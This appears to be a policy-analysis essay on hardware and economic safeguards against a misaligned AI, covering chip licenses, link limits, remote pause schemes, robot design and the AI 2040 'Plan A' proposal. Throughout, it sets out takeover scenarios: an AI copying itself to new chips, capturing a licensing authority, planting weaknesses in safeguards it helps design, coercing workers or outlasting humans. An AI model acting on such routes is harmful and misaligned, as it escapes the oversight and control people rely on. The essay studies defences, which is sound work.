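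A draft treaty article published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, would let an international agency restrict how chips operate at monitored sites. The agency could limit the chips' memory bandwidth, their rate of operations and the links between them, so that inspectors could tell permitted inference from banned training. It could also restrict numerical precision to distinguish AI from other computing. If the agency could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

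Scher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this approach. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, they write, governments must also control inference, which requires more invasive measures. Keeping the chips would also let a country that broke the agreement move quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if the coalition scrapped the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could still benefit from present AI.

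Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes looser limits, starting at 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running an AI system. The second limit equals the peak rate of about 140 GB200 racks, which by the earlier figures could run roughly 1.5 million copies of Kimi K2.6 with short inputs. This limit might restrain a superintelligence that needed enormous computing power, but it would allow the kind of AI population Karnofsky worries about.

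### Limits on the links between chips

Frontier training depends on fast links between chips, so limiting those links could prevent it without slowing any single chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In the first, the manufacturer assembles a fixed pod of chips that communicate quickly with each other and very slowly with everything else. In the second, each chip has a cryptographic identity and connects only to approved chips, up to a maximum number that a regulator can raise or lower.

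One American proposal would cap communication outside the pod at 1 gigabyte per second. Suppose each pod had a single link of this speed, held a copy of a trillion-weight model in training, and had to exchange two bytes per weight with the other pods after every step. Each exchange would take 33 minutes, which would make ordinary training impractically slow. But a finished copy of Kimi K2.6 would pass through the same link in a little over eight minutes, so the cap would do almost nothing to stop a misaligned AI from spreading to new chips.

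Fixed pods are also awkward to maintain. At the rate Meta reported, a pod of 72 chips would have six or seven serious faults a year, and the operator would need an approved way to replace any chip that failed permanently. An adjustable limit would be more convenient, but whoever controlled the regulator's authorization could lift it everywhere.

Ansari rates link-speed limits built into the chip as speculative and limits on a site's external network as near-term. Nobody has published an analysis of which speed limit would stop frontier training without hindering other scientific computing. That limit is also changing, since startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are at most a hundredth the size of Kimi K2.6, and it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

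### Chips that need a current license

A licensed chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic permit, which might cover a period of time or an amount of computing. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip whose license has expired drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel has sold a milder version, in which customers pay to unlock features of processors they already own.

The extra circuitry could be small. The most detailed design spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip, each controlling some logic that the chip cannot work without. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use half a percent of the transistors on an H100. Ansari thinks this is too few transistors once designers add protection against tampering.

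A more ambitious design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it checks each job against rules that governments can update. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari still listed the design among those that need research and development. Leading chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop working on-chip controls, and enough of the new chips would be in use after another four years. Work that began in mid-2026 would therefore reach broad coverage sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

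Licenses can block any kind of work, including inference, which the limits on training do not restrict. But they provide no way to detect whether a licensed job serves a hidden purpose. A misaligned AI that answered customers' questions while advancing its own plans would look like an ordinary licensed user until it did something that alarmed people.

### Buterin's pause button

In *d/acc*, published in January, Buterin (2025) argues for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves. The essay also proposes a way to halt hardware if making companies legally liable for harm proves too weak. Bitcoinist reports that chips in the most powerful machines would need signatures every week from several international bodies, and the machines would stop running without them.

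Buterin recommends building emergency controls that could cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time, according to a passage that Windows Central quotes. He prefers this to slowing construction now. He recommended such controls again when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on large AI data centers in December 2025, as Asianet Newsable reports.

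A cut of that size would still leave a lot of computing. By the earlier calculation, a 90 percent cut would leave enough recent Nvidia chips to run 17 million copies of Kimi K2.6, and a 99 percent cut would leave enough to run 1.7 million. If a misaligned AI controlled the remaining chips, the pause would weaken it but not stop it.

With the weekly signature, a data center could still switch to different work in minutes, but it could then run for at most a week without people's consent. A shorter license would stop the chips sooner, but a dispute or a broken connection would then be more likely to shut down services that people depend on.

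A chip license is much better protection than an ordinary off switch against an AI that plans to outlast people, because the license expires if nobody renews it, while the switch needs someone alive to use it. As long as only people could sign renewals, an AI that killed everyone would lose its licensed chips within a week. A license would do less against an AI like Agent-5 while governments still trusted it, because those governments would keep signing.

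Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote shutdown is political. Many governments would refuse to buy computers that a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, could switch off. Requiring several international bodies to agree, as Buterin suggests, would spread this power, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

The table compares the chip designs. The last three readiness ratings are Ansari's.

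| Design | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model built in | Loading another model, training | Anything the built-in model can do | Available with a small model |
| Inference-only chip | Efficient training | Running any model | Inference chips exist, but as products and not as safeguards |
| Limited links | Large training runs | Copying and running models | Near-term for a site's network, speculative inside the chip |
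| License | Unlicensed work | Licensed work with a hidden purpose | Requires research and development |
| Remote halt | Most work during a pause | Work before the pause and on exempt chips | Requires research and development; politically speculative |

### Robots and factories

Nobody seems to have worked out a proposal for robots and factories comparable to those for chips. The basic ideas are easy to state, though, and rough calculations show where they would help.

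A rule could favor single-task machines, such as dishwashers, over humanoid robots that wash dishes. This would make the machines hard to repurpose quickly, but an AI could still salvage their motors and gears. Someone would also have to choose the tasks carefully, since a machine that only replaces cooling pumps is as specialized as a bottling line but would be ideal for an AI trying to survive. The rule could be expensive, since some firms already pay extra for machines they can reconfigure.

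Limits on strength and range would do more against an AI that tried to fight. A household robot with motors too weak to lift more than five kilograms could fold laundry but could not load heavy shells. A robot that drew its power from a rail in the ceiling could not leave the building. Neither limit would stop a robot from replacing a server's power supply, which takes little strength and happens indoors. Manufacturers would also be tempted to build one strong body and restrict it in software, because a single model is cheaper to produce in bulk. The robot would then be physically capable of the restricted tasks, and only its software would prevent it from doing them.

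Robots could instead depend on a part that people must replace. Suppose each of 10 million robots needs a new joint cartridge every six months, and a person takes 15 minutes to fit it. That would take 5 million hours a year, or about 2,500 full-time jobs, which would cost very little for a fleet of that size. If everyone died, half the robots would stop within three months and the rest within six, apart from any the AI could keep going with stored cartridges. But by Cotra's reasoning, 2,500 people are few enough for an AI to coerce. The design would also work only if machines could neither make nor fit the part. Like such a part, photoresist is hard to store, but nothing about it permanently requires human labor.

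A factory could also keep one step that only people know how to do. For example, companies might agree not to train AI to repair lithography machines. This might not slow growth much at first, since Binder estimates that an economy could grow a long way before being held back by leaving one task in 20 to humans. But every company would gain by automating the step before its competitors did, and a capable AI might learn it anyway. A law that only requires a person to press a button would be a weaker safeguard, because an AI that had captured the factory could use a robot to press it.

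### Missing abilities and withheld permission

Whether licensing or specialization protects people better depends on how much industry the AI needs. Suppose licenses cover every machine in an economy, and a misaligned AI has a 10 percent chance of gaining control of the licensing authority. On average, the AI gets 10 percent of the machines' usefulness. If the machines instead have no licenses but are so specialized that only 30 percent of their usefulness survives conversion, the AI gets 30 percent.

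Specialization always stops the AI if it needs half the stock to win, but never if it needs only a fifth. Licensing works nine times in ten in either case. It is far better for the owners, who keep the full use of their machines, but its great weakness is that a failure unlocks everything at once.

Ansari argues that licensed chips do not need to be completely tamper-proof if tampering costs more than obeying the rules, or at least leaves evidence that inspectors can find. That standard is sensible for companies and governments, the adversaries Ansari considers, but it would be much less useful against an AI that no longer expected inspectors.

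### The price of specialization

Machines that are hard to convert often cost more than general-purpose ones, which makers can produce in bulk and owners can move to new work. But as Taalas shows, a chip that runs only one AI model can be far cheaper than a general-purpose chip if millions of customers want that model.

But the advantage shrinks as models improve. If the model needed for a given level of capability becomes 2.4 times smaller each year, as the earlier estimate suggests, an ordinary chip running a new model would close a 20-fold cost difference in about three and a half years. Owners would have to replace hard-wired chips often, and many would want some flexible chips to run the latest models.

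Robots are less promising than chips, since few physical tasks are repeated as often as a popular chatbot is run. A household would need a dozen single-purpose machines to match one good humanoid. Regulation would probably have to require single-purpose robots, and countries that refused to adopt the rule would have more flexible industry.

### Safeguards that AI helps to design

By the time such chips reach the market, AI will probably have done much of the design work. A misaligned AI could leave a weakness in the safeguard, and every chip of that design would have it. Ansari already considers sabotage at the design or manufacturing stage the most serious threat from hostile governments.

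The best safeguard is a design simple enough for people to check. Engineers can check whether a pod has only one outside connection, or cut open a sample of chips and look for circuits that should not be there. Each security block in the licensing design uses about 9,000 logic gates to check a permit, few enough for people to examine closely. Ansari reports recommendations to use published designs for the processor in the sealed enclosure, so that many independent experts can inspect them. The flexHEG processor would be harder to check, because it is supposed to run general-purpose programs and accept new rules without new hardware. There is also a case for settling the designs soon, while people still understand them better than the AI does.

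### Old chips and old machines

New designs don't restrict the machines that people already own. Suppose development had begun in early 2026, when the world had about 17 million H100-equivalents, and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year. By the time the first restricted chips appeared, 18 months to four years later, there would be between 70 million and 780 million unrestricted H100-equivalents. Reaching the larger number would require very rapid growth to continue for four years, but even the smaller number is far more than the 1,000 racks, or about 180,000 H100-equivalents, that could train a recent frontier model in ten days.

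One reply is that new, restricted chips would soon outnumber the old, unrestricted ones. After four more years at the same growth rate, the old chips would provide about 2 percent of the world's computing. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. They are right about the risk that somebody secretly trains a dangerous model. But if a misaligned AI used those chips in a conflict with AIs that people control, the share would matter too, because the controlled AIs would have nearly all the computing.

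Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments use sales records, power consumption, inspections and informants to find the existing chips, then move them to monitored sites. That would be a huge undertaking, but large clusters are expensive and hard to hide.

Old industrial equipment would be harder to deal with. A workshop with a few machine tools looks much like any other, and could make parts for unrestricted robots long after the law had banned new ones.

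## Steering growth into less convertible forms

A government that cannot redesign every chip and robot could still influence how many the economy builds and where. It could push output toward consumption, limit the machines that build other machines, keep one stage of production in human hands, or confine the most convertible industry to zones that inspectors watch.

### Four levers on the whole economy

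A tax on reinvested profits, or a generous payment to every citizen, would move output from factories to households. Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months instead of roughly every year. After five years it would have grown 8-fold instead of 32-fold. An AI that took over then would have a quarter as much industry and, if it reinvested everything, would need about two more years to reach the 32-fold level.

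Dollar spending is a poor measure of how far growth has shifted into less convertible forms. Binder expects human services to become expensive relative to manufactured goods, so households might spend most of their income on singers and tutors while most physical output still went into machinery. A country could therefore meet a consumption target without building fewer machine tools.

Limiting the machines that build other machines would slow growth at its source. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. A cap on machine tools, or on robots that work in robot factories, would slow the production of everything those machines later make, including homes and hospitals. But an AI could make up the lost capacity fairly quickly. If machine tools grew at four per year,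 the toolmakers' rate in the earlier invented example, an AI would make up for a tenfold cut in ln(10)/4 years, or about seven months. A delay of that length could decide a short war but would matter little to an AI willing to wait.

Having humans continue to do one stage of the work would keep part of the economy in the first phase that Davidson and Hadshar describe, in which AI directs human workers. The best stage is one that every industry depends on, such as repairing the grid, because an AI that killed everyone would then lose the rest of industry too. This would help much less against an AI that plans to keep people working, by paying or forcing them.

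Monitored zones raise the chance that people notice a conversion, without changing the machines themselves. In the earlier example of plants that people can still stop, doubling the monthly chance of discovery cut the capital an AI could expect to convert for war by more than a third. Zones add little protection against the conversion of chips that can be switched to other tasks in minutes.

### Plan A

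The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which a team led by Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is a scenario, like *AI 2027*, but it recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centers that each side's inspectors can audit. The planners think they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Companies keep training models in these data centers, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as able as the best human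 experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes the plan's terms for industry. The participating countries restrict AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much like the data centers, and cap the growth of robot and chip production at fourfold a year. In 2032, the US cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and the right to one robot costs around $200,000.

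These caps are very high. Eighty million robots is about 16 times the number of industrial robots operating worldwide in 2025. Five billion H100-equivalents is over 100 times the projected world stock for the end of 2026 and, by the earlier calculation, could run about 125 billion copies of Kimi K2.6. US output in the scenario grows a little over 80 percent a year from 2033, a continuous rate of 0.59. That matches Binder's rate for an economy that reinvests everything, runs its plants around the clock and uses today's technology. A misaligned AI that escaped control under Plan A would therefore have an enormous stock of robots and chips it could use, and most of the plan's protection comes from keeping AI under control.

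| Part of Plan A | What it does to convertibility | What it does to control |
|---|---|---|
| Traced chips in audited data centers | Nothing, since the chips can still switch jobs in minutes | Lets each country see what nearly all the chips are doing |
| Rising capability ceiling | Nothing to the machines | Keeps AIs weak enough for people to contain |
| Cap on robots and chips | Slows the growth of the usable stock | Makes it harder for one country to outgrow the other |
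| Special economic zones | Nothing to the machines, but may put a whole supply chain in one place | Exposes orders, deliveries and new construction |
| Ability to destroy each other's chips | Removes chips from the stock if a government uses it | Deters cheating |
| Citizen's dividend | Moves some output to households | Gives voters a reason to support the agreement |

The zones could even help an AI that wanted to outlast people. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* quotes the scenario's description of a giant strip mine in 2036 next to a "city-sized factory full of robots and empty of humans." According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Those workers, still more than 20 million people, could not halt the zones by walking out if none of them worked there. A mine and a factory that run without people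 are most of what Cotra's test of self-sufficiency requires. Negotiators could reduce this danger by splitting the supply chain, so that one zone made the chips, another made the precision gearboxes, and people operated the transport between them. An AI that controlled every zone would still have to replace the transport workers.

The robot permits might also make the average robot more convertible. A $200,000 permit would raise the cost of a $30,000 robot to $230,000. On Binder's assumptions, the payback time would rise from six weeks to about 46, so companies would still want robots, but they would want each permit to cover as much work as possible. They would strongly prefer a humanoid that can do ten jobs to an arm that can do one. If the law did not count a bottling line as a robot, however, companies would have a reason to automate with special-purpose equipment instead. The reviewer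 expects the definition of "robot" to cause important disputes between governments, and the definition would also determine which kind of machine the cap encouraged. Charging more for permits for versatile machines would favor specialization, but inspectors would struggle to set the price because a software update can add a new job overnight.

Davidson objects to Plan A's growing stock of chips, which he calls "dry tinder" because a collapse of the agreement could set off a much faster intelligence explosion than would have happened without the plan. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States and China could destroy each other's chips, and the robot cap would then slow the rebuilding of chip factories. The plan also provides for bombing the robots or having them destroy themselves, but the reviewer asks how reliable those provisions are. They seem even less reliable against an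 AI that had quietly won the trust of both governments, because the governments would have to decide to wreck their own economies on disputed evidence.

One variant is to heavily restrict the supply of chips instead of building many data centers and monitoring them. A staff member of Lightcone, which helped with the scenario, suggests this in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would do far more than Plan A to limit what an AI could capture. Another commenter would also like the world to have less computing power, but warns that limits on giant computing clusters might not prevent extinction by themselves, because researchers might find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware.

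### Consumer industries compared

A house is nearly useless to an AI, but the cranes, excavators and steel mills used to build houses can also be used to build factories. A housing boom would tie up a lot of steel and concrete, but the robots that built the houses would still be available for other work.

How convertible medicine is depends more on the AI's aims. Hospital beds and hip replacements are of little use to it, and care that people provide by hand adds almost no convertible capital. But drug research runs on data centers and biology laboratories. Astral Codex Ten warns that someone could use the technology that cures cancer to make biological weapons. A few automated laboratories could be more useful than the whole steel industry to an AI planning to release a pathogen, even though they would be a tiny share of the total value of capital.

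Live entertainment leaves behind little more than a theater, but AI-generated entertainment requires data centers. Suppose a billion people each spend four hours a day talking with AI characters that produce 35 tokens per second. On average, about 167 million conversations would be running at once. By the earlier calculation for inputs of 25,000 tokens, serving them would occupy nearly all of the 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips in the world at the end of 2025. The same chips could instead run about 167 million copies of a misaligned AI. Generated video would probably require much more computing.

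Phones and personal computers are harder to misuse because billions of people own them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Nobody could assemble that many in secret. The article also considers rapid growth in the output of consumer hardware. With ten times as many devices, the necessary share would fall to between 0.5 and 1 percent, which a determined government or AI might find much easier to hide. The factories that make the devices' chips would also have grown.

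Personal robots are the worst case because official statistics would count them as consumption, yet a general-purpose robot bought to cook and clean could also repair a data center. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so a robot for each would far exceed Plan A's cap for 2032. The robots would also be in homes, outside any industrial zone. A government that taxed investment and encouraged consumption might therefore speed up the spread of the most convertible machines. To avoid this, it would have to favor particular kinds of consumption, such as homes and services that people provide, over AI-generated entertainment and household robots.

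### Competition between firms and states

Binder doubts that any government could hold back an automated economy for long. If one US state regulates the robots away, he argues, the factories and their profits move to neighboring states. If the United States gives up the technology and China does not, China soon has a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing robots and AI. Binder argues that some country would allow them, because it would become vastly richer within a few years.

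Consumers' interests also favor reinvestment. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, in simulations with its GATE model, the later consumption made possible by AI could easily justify investing far more in it than we do today. Kokotajlo shares Binder's premise about rivalry. In an earlier interview with Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that whoever first built a robot economy run by superintelligence would gain unheard-of economic and military advantages.

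The strictest restraint would be the easiest for a country outside the agreement to exploit. Suppose that country has a twentieth as much industry as the members and grows at a continuous rate of 0.95 a year, the highest of Binder's rates that include construction delays. If the members grow at Plan A's rate of 0.59, the outside country catches up in ln(20)/0.36, or about 8.3 years. If the members limit their growth to 30 percent a year, it catches up in about 4.4 years. Industry that moved there would also be beyond the reach of the members' inspectors, so a misaligned AI could direct it more easily.

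Alexander considers the collapse of Plan A's agreement the biggest risk of going too slowly, and points out that arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and all of them are in the United States, China or countries close to one of the two. An enforced tie would suit China, which is behind, and other countries would get data centers and a share of the wealth. Plan A also calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

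This case is much stronger for chips than for robots, which many more companies can make. The two governments would also have trouble dividing a robot cap. Chinese factories installed nine times as many industrial robots as American factories did in 2025. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, as the reviewer notes, while a limit based on existing numbers would preserve it. Poor countries would also object to a cap based on present shares. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, argues that they should do everything they can to own more robots, because whoever owns the robots will get rich.

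Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's writers individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that nobody can test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, replies to such doubts that verification and strong transparency would help a lot even if governments carried out the rest badly. That is plausible for the data centers. But with roughly even odds of failure within a decade, Davidson's objection becomes serious, because a collapse in 2035 would leave far more chips and robots available than exist today.

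### The price of slower growth

Slower investment would shorten lives as well as make them less comfortable. Proenca argues that if poor countries fail to catch up after AI transforms rich ones, hundreds of millions of people will fall behind, and some will go hungry and die earlier than they had to. A policy that delayed the machines everywhere would also delay poor countries in catching up.

A RAND study gives a rough estimate of how much economic growth would be lost by keeping AI narrower. It compares a "Tool World" of specialized systems that make people more productive with an "Agent World" of systems that act on their own and replicate themselves. In its simulations of 2025 to 2045, adopting agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster a year. Over 20 years, that gap would leave the slower economy about half as large as the faster one. The comparison concerns software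 more than machinery, but relying on single-purpose robots would probably also slow growth, since each robot could take over less of the work.

Plan A requires much less sacrifice. According to a footnote in the scenario, quoted in a comment on the AI Futures Project's release post, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s despite severe limits on AI and robots. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. If automation is slower than he expects, growth might never reach the cap of fourfold a year, which would then impose little burden beyond the inspections. The dividend could weaken the restraint, though, because it would give every voter a large personal stake in building more data centers. According to Alexander, it is pegged to computing and rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

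### Working on alignment instead

If developers could reliably give AI systems the goals people intended, nobody would need to make factories hard to convert, and people could keep all the growth. Alignment work also protects against an AI that does damage using only data centers, a threat that most measures aimed at industry would barely reduce.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take a similar position. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. If slowing it became necessary, they would shift companies' resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They would also develop verification technology now so that rivals could reach agreements later. Work on safety and verification would not affect growth, but spreading existing AI faster would put more chips and robots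 into ordinary businesses.

Plan A proposes the slowdown mainly to give researchers time for alignment, so it does not treat the two approaches as alternatives. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that the time would be enough. Zvi quotes his view that people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers, and that a full shutdown would have a better chance. At Plan A's growth rate, making three-quarters of industry useless to an AI would delay the AI by about 2.3 years. That could matter a great deal if alignment researchers were close to a solution, but if Soares is right, they would need far longer.
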